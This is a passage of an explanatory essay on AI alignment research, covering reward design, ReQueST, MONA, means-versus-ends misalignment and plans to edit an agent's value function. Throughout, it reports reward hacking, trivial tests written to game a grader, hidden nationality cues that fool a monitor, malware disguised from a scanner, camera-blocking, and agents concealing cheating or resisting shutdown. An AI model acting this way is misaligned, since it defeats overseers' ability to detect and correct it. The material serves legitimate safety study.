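If the agent has thought of only the first two plans, the method works well. The agent begins with hard training, the user complains of exhaustion, and the network halves the weight on steps and triples the weight on sleep. The agent then switches to the evening walk.

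An agent that has thought of all four plans straps the tracker to the paint shaker under either of the first two sets of weights. If the network then learns to give steps no weight, the agent drugs the user. The network could also learn a subtler rule than a weighted sum, such as giving no credit beyond 10,000 steps or eight hours of sleep. With the middle set of weights, those limits would lower the paint shaker's score to 29 and the drug's to 24, and the walk would win again with 32. The agent would then have a reason to look for a way to fool the heart-rate sensor.

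In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that this pattern is general. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, or make copies of itself to gather money in case it helps. He imagines the network choosing among reward functions with 100 adjustable weights, and calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit" because, if every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behaviour in a capable agent, no way of choosing between them would make the agent safe.

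Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could also be the agent's single overall objective, with the other signals only serving it. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice if making too many paperclips distressed people, and would change course. Silver adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that if the reward depends on signs of happiness, the agent can get more reward by forcing people to show those signs, or by altering people so that they do.

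Recognizing distress also does not give an agent a reason to relieve it. In Byrnes's example, you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream and learn what he wants and how he is getting it, but this makes you want to join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Similarly, a hunter works out what a deer wants without wanting it on the deer's behalf. People often do adopt the desires of those they admire, because humans have social drives. An agent trained on heart rates and sales figures would need something in its reward function to play the role of those drives.

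A commenter on the post thought that ordinary human feedback would deal with the fitness and Spanish examples, since an agent still forming its values couldn't yet force anyone to approve of it. The commenter expected goal misgeneralization instead. Byrnes answered that a competent learner doesn't stay with the strategies it found first. A chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but later learns when to sacrifice it. Feedback may still shape an agent well while the agent is weak, but the two disagree about whether what it learns then will last.

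### Train, observe, fix

Developers already correct reinforcement learning agents by trial and error. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". He considers it a great approach for current systems and expects it to work for some time. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles, its designers could respond by rewarding progress round the course.

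He argues that the loop will fail once an agent is good enough at planning in the real world, because the agent will then plan around being switched off or edited as it would any other obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to object may hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 5 from doing its task honestly and 10 from cheating. Its programmers catch this kind of cheating 80% of the time, and an agent they catch gets nothing, so cheating is worth 2 on average and the agent does the task. Now suppose it thinks of a disguised cheat that yields 9 and that the programmers would catch only 5% of the time. This is worth 8.55 on average, so the agent prefers it to doing the task. The threat of correction kept the agent honest when it could think only of the obvious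 cheat, but now gives it a reason to choose the disguised one.

This makes success in the loop hard to interpret. Byrnes suggests that developers who saw early warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt at deception, would adjust the training until the signs disappeared and then congratulate themselves. Their record of fixes would look the same whether they had removed the motive or only taught the agent to hide it.

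Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reach a similar conclusion by examining what overseers must be able to do. Correcting an agent after it misbehaves works only if people can recognise the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the agent with the corrected version before serious damage occurs. The researchers consider these reasonable assumptions for current systems. Their example of a future failure is an agent trained to make money with a computer, which discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The idea that such rewards teach concealment is also the basis of a separate argument by Byrnes about rewards that depend only on behaviour.

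Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They don't guarantee perfect alignment, but they expect that people can often correct a faulty reward step by step, much as people revise the goals they set one another when they see someone gaming those goals. They also point out that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow how quickly an AI can improve itself.

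Their comparison with people works best when the two sides have similar abilities. An employer can usually revise an employee's targets because the employee can't prevent it. Byrnes's argument is about an agent that could prevent such a revision, and the sketch doesn't explain how the network would get honest feedback from a user the agent can deceive. But his argument also requires an agent that wants something its programmers don't and can plan far enough ahead to protect it. ReQueST tries to prevent the first condition, and MONA the second.

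### Rating what the agent imagines

People can correct a planning agent's objective before it acts if they can see the behaviour it simulates. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The agent first learns a world model from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate short episodes. People label each moment in these episodes as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward value. Once people are satisfied with what the reward model has learned, the agent uses it to plan in the real environment.

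Random episodes would waste the judges' time, so the agent searches for four kinds of useful ones:

- Episodes on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
- Episodes that the reward model rates very highly, which expose mistakes that a planner would exploit.
- Episodes that it rates very badly, which show whether it has understood what is unsafe.
- Episodes unlike any that people have already labelled.

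The search maximizes J + λ log p, where J measures how useful an episode is in one of these ways and p is the probability the world model assigns to it. A high λ keeps the episodes realistic, while a low λ allows strange but informative ones.

In a simple navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. Reddy and colleagues trained it from the lower left corner, far from the trap, and tested it from the upper right. Agents that received feedback only on places they had visited never learned about the trap, and 75% of their attempts failed. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions inside the trap and requested feedback on them. It learned to recognize every unsafe position in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap.

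This worked because λ was 0, which let the agent ask about positions it could not reach from its training corner. In a car-racing game, the opposite setting did best because unrealistic images of the track were hard to label. The judges in these experiments were programs that gave correct answers by consulting the true reward function. The world model had learned from random movements, which might be dangerous in a real environment.

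In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used people in place of the programs. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Rating the episodes generated by the model took only 10 hours. The contractors drew a curve over each clip to show how good every moment was, rather than choosing labels. To plan, the agent used the model to predict the results of 128 random sequences of 100 actions. It carried out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted return, then planned again.

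In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. A standard model-free agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls over the whole process. Nearly all of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before.

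Another version tested reward tampering. The reward the standard agent received depended on the distance between two red blocks. The agent learned to push them apart, which kept its reward high whatever it did about the apples. The ReQueST agent instead planned with ratings from the contractors, who had marked being close to the blocks as bad. It was the only agent in the comparison that could do the task. In the smaller arenas it still bumped into the blocks fairly often, because they stood between it and the apples.

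These results are good evidence that people can teach a planner to avoid a danger without letting it experience that danger. But they depend on people being able to recognize the danger, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that no human judge would recognize. Some accidents give no warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so people may have no nearly unsafe moments to mark. And some tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, have too few experts to supply careful recordings.

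Rahtz and colleagues also had to fix a problem in the apple experiment by hand. They had told the contractors to give higher ratings as the agent got closer to an apple, so an agent that maximized those ratings would walk up to an apple and stand beside it forever. They therefore programmed a bonus of 100 points for the moment when a high predicted rating suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

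### When judges reward the means

The contractors' ratings gave credit for standing beside an apple, which is a means to eating it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, first released in 2025, that even slight confusion of means with ends can lead an agent to behave as badly as possible.

The example has three situations: waiting, halfway and the goal. The agent receives a large reward at the goal, say 20, a reward of -1 at halfway, and nothing while waiting. When it tries to leave the waiting situation, it succeeds rarely, say once in 100 steps. From halfway it can stay or move on to the goal, after which it has to start waiting again. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, and no other behaviour earns more per step.

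Halfway has a low reward, −1, but a high value because the goal is one step away. Counting from the waiting situation, its value is about 18.6. If a judge's ratings are 90% reward and 10% value, Halfway gets a rating of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96, while the goal's rating stays close to 20.

| What the agent does | Average rating per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal each time | 0.21 | 0.19 |
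| Stays halfway for ever | 0.96 | −1 |

An agent trained on these ratings stays halfway and incurs the penalty at every step, which gives it the worst possible average. In this case, it starts doing so once value makes up about 6% of the ratings. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the same behaviour if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

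Human judges have good reasons to consider future consequences as well as immediate reward. Someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age, and someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards shows people two clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. If they also consider where each clip leads, the method can learn the wrong reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant when there are enough comparisons and each covers a single move from the same starting point.

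The mathematics covers only their small example, but they argue that the danger is wider. It arises where a highly rewarded situation is hard to return to and a promising but unrewarding one is easy to stay in. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns credit each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute might keep getting patients to do so and never cure them, since cured patients leave. An agent that earned credit for steps towards shutting itself down might have a reason to keep running so that it could take more of them.

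Designers of fixed guardrails can make the same mistake by penalizing something that is only a warning sign, and users can make it by praising progress. Separating means from ends in the ratings is one remedy, but the result suggests that even a nearly perfect separation may not be enough. MONA instead allows judges to mix the two and changes how the agent uses their ratings.

### Approval one step at a time

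MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent is short-sighted, and the overseer looks ahead on its behalf. After each step, an overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Training makes the agent choose the action with the highest sum of:

immediate reward + approval

In effect, MONA scores a plan over only one step and replaces the agent's own value function with the overseer's judgement, so what happens later in the task doesn't affect the score. The short horizon is fixed, the agent learns its policy, and the overseer is a person or another AI model.

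This solves the halfway problem. Suppose the overseer approves of each move according to the value of the situation it leads to. Staying halfway earns approval of about 18.6 and moving on to the goal earns about 19.8, so the agent moves on. It has no incentive to stay and collect 18.6 repeatedly, because later approval doesn't count towards the present choice.

MONA is mainly meant to stop cheating that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of diagrams as Everitt and colleagues to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its immediate situation, reward and approval, but not any later ones. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that would increase its reward only later, even if it knows how and the overseer would never notice. They tested this in three environments, where ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards and differed in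 whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did much better on tests that neither agent had seen.

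In the second, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat this limit, although a monitor found no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide the information in their tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its results.

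The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, so the agent is meant to earn only one point. An agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. It also unlearned the trick when Farquhar and colleagues started it from a policy that always cheated, so MONA can remove the behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* used the original code to reproduce the contrast between the two methods in 2026, and began testing learned approval.

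None of these agents was a large planner with a learned world model. The language models chose their actions from a policy, and their tasks had only two steps. The results support the general point that removing later rewards from a planner's objective removes its incentive for a multi-step trick, but they don't show how well an overseer could guide a planner through a task of thousands of steps.

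### What approval may depend on

The protection depends on the overseer predicting results instead of observing them. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a separate, frozen model and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. This happened even though the agent was not influencing its own later decisions, because the approval again contained information about the outcome.

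The researchers rank several ways of producing approval by how much it depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this is also the most restrictive, because it rules out plans they could understand but not carry out. The researchers expect that it will often be better for overseers to estimate how useful the step would be if the agent carried on, without watching what it does next. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice a hidden code in a loan summary and bid up the approval without telling anyone why. The method that depends most on outcomes is to wait for the real result and reward the agent accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

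Imperfect approval can still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the Camera Dropbox game. Performance fell, but even with large errors they could find a horizon, somewhat longer than one step, at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. When they changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the safe horizon also became longer. A developer could therefore trade some safety for ability by lengthening the horizon slightly, but would have to guess how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes.

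MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. An agent that writes code can hard-code the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, and an agent in conversation can flatter the user. Either agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the step it has just taken. The method removes only the incentive its own training would create, so a model that learned to cheat elsewhere may still cheat.

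### The price of being understood

A MONA agent will normally earn less measured reward than one trained on the whole task, as it did in the programming experiment. How much real ability it loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with perfect approval the agent would act optimally. If the approval instead reflects what a human expert could achieve from each situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as a perfect imitator. It can outperform the expert by choosing better single steps, but it can't learn a multi-step strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognize.

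Their example is the 37th move in the second game that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning to play it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is faulty, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the fault, and MONA excludes both. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

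Silver and Sutton want agents to find the strategies that MONA excludes, and they object to rewards based on human predictions because such rewards rule those strategies out. Byrnes notes that the MONA paper describes these strategies in strikingly similar language but treats them as a danger rather than a benefit, even though both groups include DeepMind researchers. He thinks both are right, because creative long-term plans that people don't understand make an agent more capable and less safe. He considers MONA too limiting and reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI will probably need long-term goals.

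## Writing a chosen goal into the value function

Most of the proposals so far shape an agent's learned objective indirectly, by training it with rewards or ratings. In 2023 Byrnes suggested that developers instead write the goal directly into the value function. They would let the agent learn about the world, find the idea they want it to care about among the things it has learned, and assign that idea a high value.

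He called this a "plan for mediocre alignment". He was hoping for a future much better than today's world, not the best possible one. He had no strong reason to think the plan would work and no strong reason to think it wouldn't, but it was what he would try if someone published an algorithm for dangerous brain-like AGI the next day. It has five steps:

1. Train the agent until it has the concept "human flourishing". An agent that has seen a lot of human language will have one, because it has to work out what people mean by those words.
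2. Find the concept. For example, play the agent videos and record which of its artificial neurons are active when a character says "human flourishing".
3. Check the concept by studying when else those neurons are active and what they connect to.
4. Edit the value function so that this pattern of activity gets an extremely high value.
5. Let the agent's other values fade, while ordinary learning gives new value to whatever helps people flourish.

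In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes adds a safeguard to the last step. The programmers would change the learning algorithm so that the value of "human flourishing" could never fade and no other value could grow to rival it.

Byrnes considers the choice of concept an open question. He picked "human flourishing" because people can compare it with real situations. He rejected "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, because he couldn't say whether any particular scenario was an example of it. He also rejected a suggestion along the lines of "increase the total well-being of all sentient beings", because it combines several thoughts and the edit needs a single concept.

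### How one value spreads to many plans

Someone who comes to love the moon may start collecting moon-themed trading cards or volunteer to train as an astronaut, though nobody taught them to value either. Byrnes explains this with a simple model in which the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

value of a thought = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is the value of one part, and each w is that part's share of the thought. The shares add up to 1 and depend on what the thinker is paying attention to. The thought of a moon poster is partly "the moon", partly "a poster" and partly "a white circle on black", so it gets some of the moon's value.

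Suppose the developers set the value of "human flourishing" to 10 and everything else to 0. The thought of recharging its battery is worth 0 to the agent by itself, but "recharge in order to help people flourish" has two parts, and with equal weights its value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agent therefore has a reason to recharge as long as it remembers that recharging lets it help people flourish.

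Byrnes doubts that a real agent could work out the purpose of everything it does every time, so the fifth step lets useful means regain some value of their own, just as putting on one's shoes can come to feel worthwhile. If the value of recharging rises to 4, the full thought scores 7, and recharging scores 4 even when the agent isn't thinking about people.

Averaging alone isn't enough, however, because "Put an end to human flourishing" also contains the concept and, with equal weights, would also score 5. Byrnes addresses this in a footnote about a villain who blows up the moon. He suggests that such a thought has two stages, with the moon present and then absent, and that its value depends on the change between them, much as a temporal-difference error does. Going from 10 to 0 would then count as a loss of 10. He leaves out the details and expects them to be obvious by the time anyone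 builds AGI. The plan depends on them, because without some rule of this kind the edit would make harming people about as attractive as helping them.

### Tagging the wrong pattern

The video method can easily pick out the wrong neurons. The pattern that is active when a character says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, or it might represent "someone says these words in a video". Suppose it represents the second, and the developers give the pattern a value of 10. A new video of an actor saying the words matches the pattern at 0.9 and scores 9. A town full of flourishing people matches it at only 0.6 and scores 6, so the agent would choose to make videos rather than help the town.

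This is the coin-and-wall problem again, except that the developers can investigate before the agent has any stake in the answer. They could show it a silent film of a happy village and a film of someone giving a speech about human flourishing to starving prisoners. The right pattern should respond more to the village, and the wrong one more to the speech. Byrnes proposes checks like this but doesn't say how many would be enough. He also points out that the agent has to learn that the world is real and videos are not. That might require some training in a robot body, which would slow a developer down relative to its competitors.

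A mistake at this stage could be permanent. Byrnes thinks the agent wouldn't deceive itself about flourishing because it would judge a plan to do so by its present values. By the same reasoning, an agent that loved videos would have a reason to go on loving them.

### If the planner has to be found too

The plan assumes that programmers know where the value function is. John Wentworth (2022), an alignment researcher, proposed a similar plan without that assumption in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and called it "Just Retarget the Search". Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. Wentworth argues that if it were good enough, people could align an AI directly by finding its concept for whatever they want it to pursue, finding the process it uses to search for plans, and rewiring that process to aim at the concept.

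Byrnes says that his design keeps beliefs and desires in two separate learned structures, while Wentworth expects one larger structure that contains both implicitly. Wentworth therefore needs the trained network to have developed both a usable concept of the target and a general-purpose search that can work towards any goal it is given. He hopes it will have the concept because of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Byrnes also needs the concept, but his design provides something like the search.

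Wentworth's main argument for the approach is that it removes the inner alignment problem entirely. If people set the target of the search themselves, training can't give the agent a different one. They still have to choose a good target. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values".

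Several commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that a trained system would contain a search anyone could redirect. One argued that searching takes a lot of computation, so a capable system might compare only ten plans, or a million, and most of its intelligence would go into deciding which plans to consider. Changing how it ranks those plans wouldn't change which ones it considers. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were changed from winning to ending up with as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its rules of thumb for spotting winning moves would be useless and its tables of solved endgames would need recalculating.

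Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a target is a helpful guide wherever the target is. He added that people redirect their own planning all the time, and listed tasks one person had done at work over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A system that can do this must be able to call its search on one subproblem after another, so people would only have to change the goal of the outermost call. The first critic accepted that a network could be built this way, but still expected real systems to rely more on specialized habits.

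Byrnes's plan does not require finding a search process, but the objection about habits still applies. In an agent like MuZero, editing the value function would not change the policy that guides the search or the range of actions for which the world model is accurate. The agent might rate human flourishing above everything else and still be poor at thinking of ways to bring it about, at least until it had practised.

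### Choosing a goal or building one

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, grouped these two proposals in 2024 under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". He included a third case, in which people give a language-model agent its goal in ordinary words. In all three, the system first learns its concepts, by any method that works, and people then pick one of those concepts as the goal. The search process and the objective can be explicit parts of the system, as in Byrnes's design, or emerge in training, as in Wentworth's.

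Herd argues that picking a concept is easier than creating one through reward. He compares the task to explaining kindness to an alien who doesn't speak your language. Training by reward is like acting out many examples of people helping each other, from which the alien might conclude that you meant something like charity, and think poorly of it. If you could read the alien's mind, you could instead wait until it was thinking about kindness and signal "that!"

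He also expects learning by prediction to produce richer concepts than learning from reward, because an agent that predicts finds out in detail what happened after each guess, whereas a reward is a single number for how well things went. People would then be choosing a goal from the agent's best concepts.

The contrast may be less sharp than Herd makes it, because reinforcement learning on a network that already knows a lot may also work mainly by selecting among existing concepts. But reward then selects whichever fitting concept is easiest to pick up, as it usually selected shape over colour in Brown and Young's mazes. With a direct edit, people at least choose the concept and can inspect it first. Herd's case is strongest on this point and weaker on what happens after the edit, and he agrees that a concept's meaning can change whenever any part of the network goes on learning. He therefore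 expects developers to keep the ability to correct their agent, and favours modest goals such as doing what the user means and checking first.

### When to make the edit

The developers have to edit the value function after the agent understands human flourishing but before it is willing and able to stop them. If they edit too early, they may attach the value to a crude idea, such as smiling faces. If they wait too long, the agent may have copied itself elsewhere or learned to disguise its thoughts.

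Byrnes hopes there is a gap between the two that developers can find. They could keep the agent in a sealed environment, or have it learn to predict before it acts. Herd is more confident, because deep networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable pace. He thinks developers could pause an agent below human level and make several attempts. Wentworth would retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it has only partly formed, so that a badly aimed planner never matures. None of them has a test for when the gap opens or closes.

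Timing also affects which goals developers can choose. Many people would prefer an agent that wants to be helpful and to accept correction, because mistakes would then be easier to fix. But developers would have to tag the concept "*I* am being helpful", which Byrnes thinks is much harder to find than the concept of flourishing. A video of other people being helpful would identify only "someone is being helpful". To find the first-person version, developers would have to catch the agent while it was sincerely helping them. An agent that was pretending to help would behave the same way, and tagging the pattern active at that moment might make it want to pretend.

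Herd suggests asking the agent to think about doing whatever it is told, using interpretability tools to check that it is thinking about that, and then strengthening the links from the active neurons to the value function. He accepts that a deceptive agent could defeat this if the tools aren't good enough. The method is safest with an agent too simple to deceive anyone, but such an agent may have only a simple idea of what being helpful involves.

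### Means that compete with the goal

Once useful means have regained some value, the value function does not distinguish them from ends. Byrnes grants that an agent reflecting on its life might decide to pursue them even if doing so harmed human flourishing, much as the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze kept collecting keys it had no use for.

He expects a means to end up with less value than the end it serves, because value normally spreads backwards that way in temporal-difference learning. That may not be enough to stop the agent from favouring the means. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10 and recharging has risen to 8. A plan to enlarge the charging network might be nine tenths about charging and one tenth about flourishing, so it scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. Helping a neighbour might be half about flourishing and half about something neutral, which scores 5. The agent builds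 more chargers, even though flourishing is still its most valued concept.

The safeguard that Byrnes added in 2025 would help here. If the programmers stop any means from rising above 3, the charging network scores 3.7, which is less than the neighbour scores. The limit might make the agent less capable, depending on how much of its work it does by learned habit rather than foresight. Byrnes thinks that any desires its habits need can probably stay too weak to outweigh the main one, and that the agent could still be very powerful.

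### Too much updating or too little

Further training can also undo the edit. If the value function keeps learning from a reward function that gives no reward for human flourishing, a value of 10 falls below 1 after nine updates at a learning rate of 0.25. Someone therefore has to limit the updates, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* Byrnes argues that this raises a dilemma for almost every way of giving an agent goals.

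A brain-like AGI would have two learning processes running all the time. One updates its knowledge, such as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, such as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Byrnes thinks that switching off the first would make the agent useless, but that the second can be switched off or restricted.

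If the second process keeps running, the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including the parts its designers got wrong, which results in specification gaming. Byrnes compares this pressure to a river that "wants to flow into the sea", because a learning algorithm tends to find a way around obstacles its designers put up.

If the process stops, the agent keeps whatever desires it has at that point. Nothing corrects them afterward, so the danger is goal misgeneralization. Those desires depend on accidents of training, which Byrnes calls "path dependence." He considers this the smaller problem, particularly for his own plan, in which people deliberately choose the main desire.

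Byrnes doubts that developers can give an agent the right desire by stopping training early. Machine-learning engineers often stop early because a network tends to learn the simple pattern in its data before it starts memorizing the noise. Wentworth suggested in 2020 that human values might be the simple pattern and the flaws in the feedback the noise. Byrnes points out that "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the agent to keep track of what others believe, so the first isn't obviously simpler. He expects an agent to learn the second one first, because people who catch it misleading them show their annoyance immediately. In that case, the agent would not have the right desire early in training, so stopping then wouldn't help.

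He concludes that any useful limit has to block some updates to desires and allow others. His plan does this by protecting one value and capping the rest.

### When a concept comes apart

Protecting the value that the agent assigns to "human flourishing" doesn't stop the concept's meaning from changing. The concept is a bundle of associations in the world model, which keeps learning, and new situations can separate features that used to occur together. Concept extrapolation is the problem of how the agent applies the concept in those situations. Byrnes regards it as the main danger of updating desires too little.

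Suppose the agent's concept combines comfort, health, freedom and friendship, and that people had roughly equal amounts of all four in everything it has seen. Then someone invents a drug that keeps people healthy and blissful but permanently sedated.

| | Comfort | Health | Freedom | Friendship | Match with equal weights | Match with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good ordinary life | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
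| Permanent sedation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both sets of weights produce the same output for every life the agent has seen, so tests on familiar cases could not have distinguished them. Once the drug exists, an agent with the second set sedates people, while an agent with the first leaves them alone. A capable agent with the second set also has a reason to invent the drug itself.

Byrnes's own examples are less dramatic. If people use technology to alter themselves drastically, their lives may no longer match "human flourishing" very well, and an agent that values human flourishing might try to prevent the change. For an agent that values being helpful, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith would fit some of what people mean by help but badly conflict with the rest.

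A person who faces such a case thinks it over and notices how each possibility feels. Byrnes doesn't know what an edited agent would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. As it came to understand people better, it might also replace its confused old concept with better ones. These would start with no value, so the agent would become indifferent to people.

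He thinks a kind of illusion makes this problem look easier than it is. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own reactions, so the concept always seems to extend to new cases in a way they approve of. The agent has only the bundle of associations, with no such reactions to consult unless someone also gives it human-like social drives, which is a different plan.

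One solution would be to choose as the goal a concept that stays precise in every future the agent could create. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he knows of no such concept that would also be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly and help protect the world against other, dangerous AGIs. He also thinks supporters of natural abstractions overlook that an agent judging a new technology has to evaluate the world that would exist after people adopted it, where the natural concepts may differ from today's.

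### Do models already extend moral concepts well?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is much more optimistic about an agent's ability to judge outcomes. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he expects an AI's grasp of human values to carry over to new situations further than its abilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. He is arguing against the common fear that an AI's abilities will carry over while its grasp of human values does not.

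Part of Millidge's evidence comes from engineering. Reward models are often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large model, and they perform well without much engineering effort. Language models, trained on an enormous amount of human discussion of ethics, also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do. Millidge adds that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. An agent that is unsure about an outcome can also be cautious and assume it is bad.

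These arguments support the early steps of Byrnes's plan, since they make it likely that a capable agent will have a good concept of human flourishing for developers to find. They are less reassuring about what happens when a planner optimizes for that concept. Millidge warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find the reward model's errors, especially if the policy is more powerful. Playing safe, like any penalty for uncertainty, would also count against good new plans. Millidge considers it trivial to make a model-based agent plan for a given value function, but says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that also relies on learned habits.

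Byrnes replies that language models do well on strange scenarios because these aren't new to them. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He has in mind changes as great as those between ancient Egypt and the present, for which no such reactions exist yet.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that ancient Egyptians would probably be appalled by modern morality, so it isn't clear that people extend their own concepts well either. For most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, including those who saw it every day. The commenter believes that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which a model can learn from text, and would rather have the world run by a being with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way. But he attributes the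 good behaviour of language models mostly to their imitation of human writing, and he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to learn by imitation in that sense.

The commenter is right that human judgement is a poor standard of perfection. But the plan depends less on whether an agent can answer moral questions well than on whether its answers determine which plans it prefers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some evidence that the first does not guarantee the second. Its researchers gave a language model extra training on documents intended to make it more aligned, and compared it with a model trained on misaligned documents. The two differed on tests that resembled the documents, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar, and there was no substantial difference on more realistic chat and agent tasks. This was an early result about one model and one training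 method, and it did not involve editing a value function. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a value will carry over to new situations because the concept does.

### Why Byrnes lost confidence

In 2023 Byrnes was more hopeful about this approach than many of his colleagues, some of whom thought that trying to give an AGI a particular goal would almost certainly produce an unrelated one. By August 2025 he was more pessimistic, mainly because of concept extrapolation. That December, in *My AGI safety research*, he objected that the plan clashes with continuous learning and with a changing world. He added that it would create a motivation unlike that of any person or animal that has ever lived, so nobody has experience of how such an agent would behave. He also called the plan "a hacky mess", but said the same of his main alternative, basing the reward function on human social drives.

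His opinion of the plan fell further in 2026. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he is now much more pessimistic about it than about the alternative. He says he had kept rejecting one idea because it updated desires too much, then rejecting the next because it updated them too little. He eventually noticed that human societies face the same dilemma and would face it even if AGI were impossible. If he has to pick, he now leans towards letting desires go on updating, as they do in people, and relying on the agent's own foresight to protect the values it considers important.

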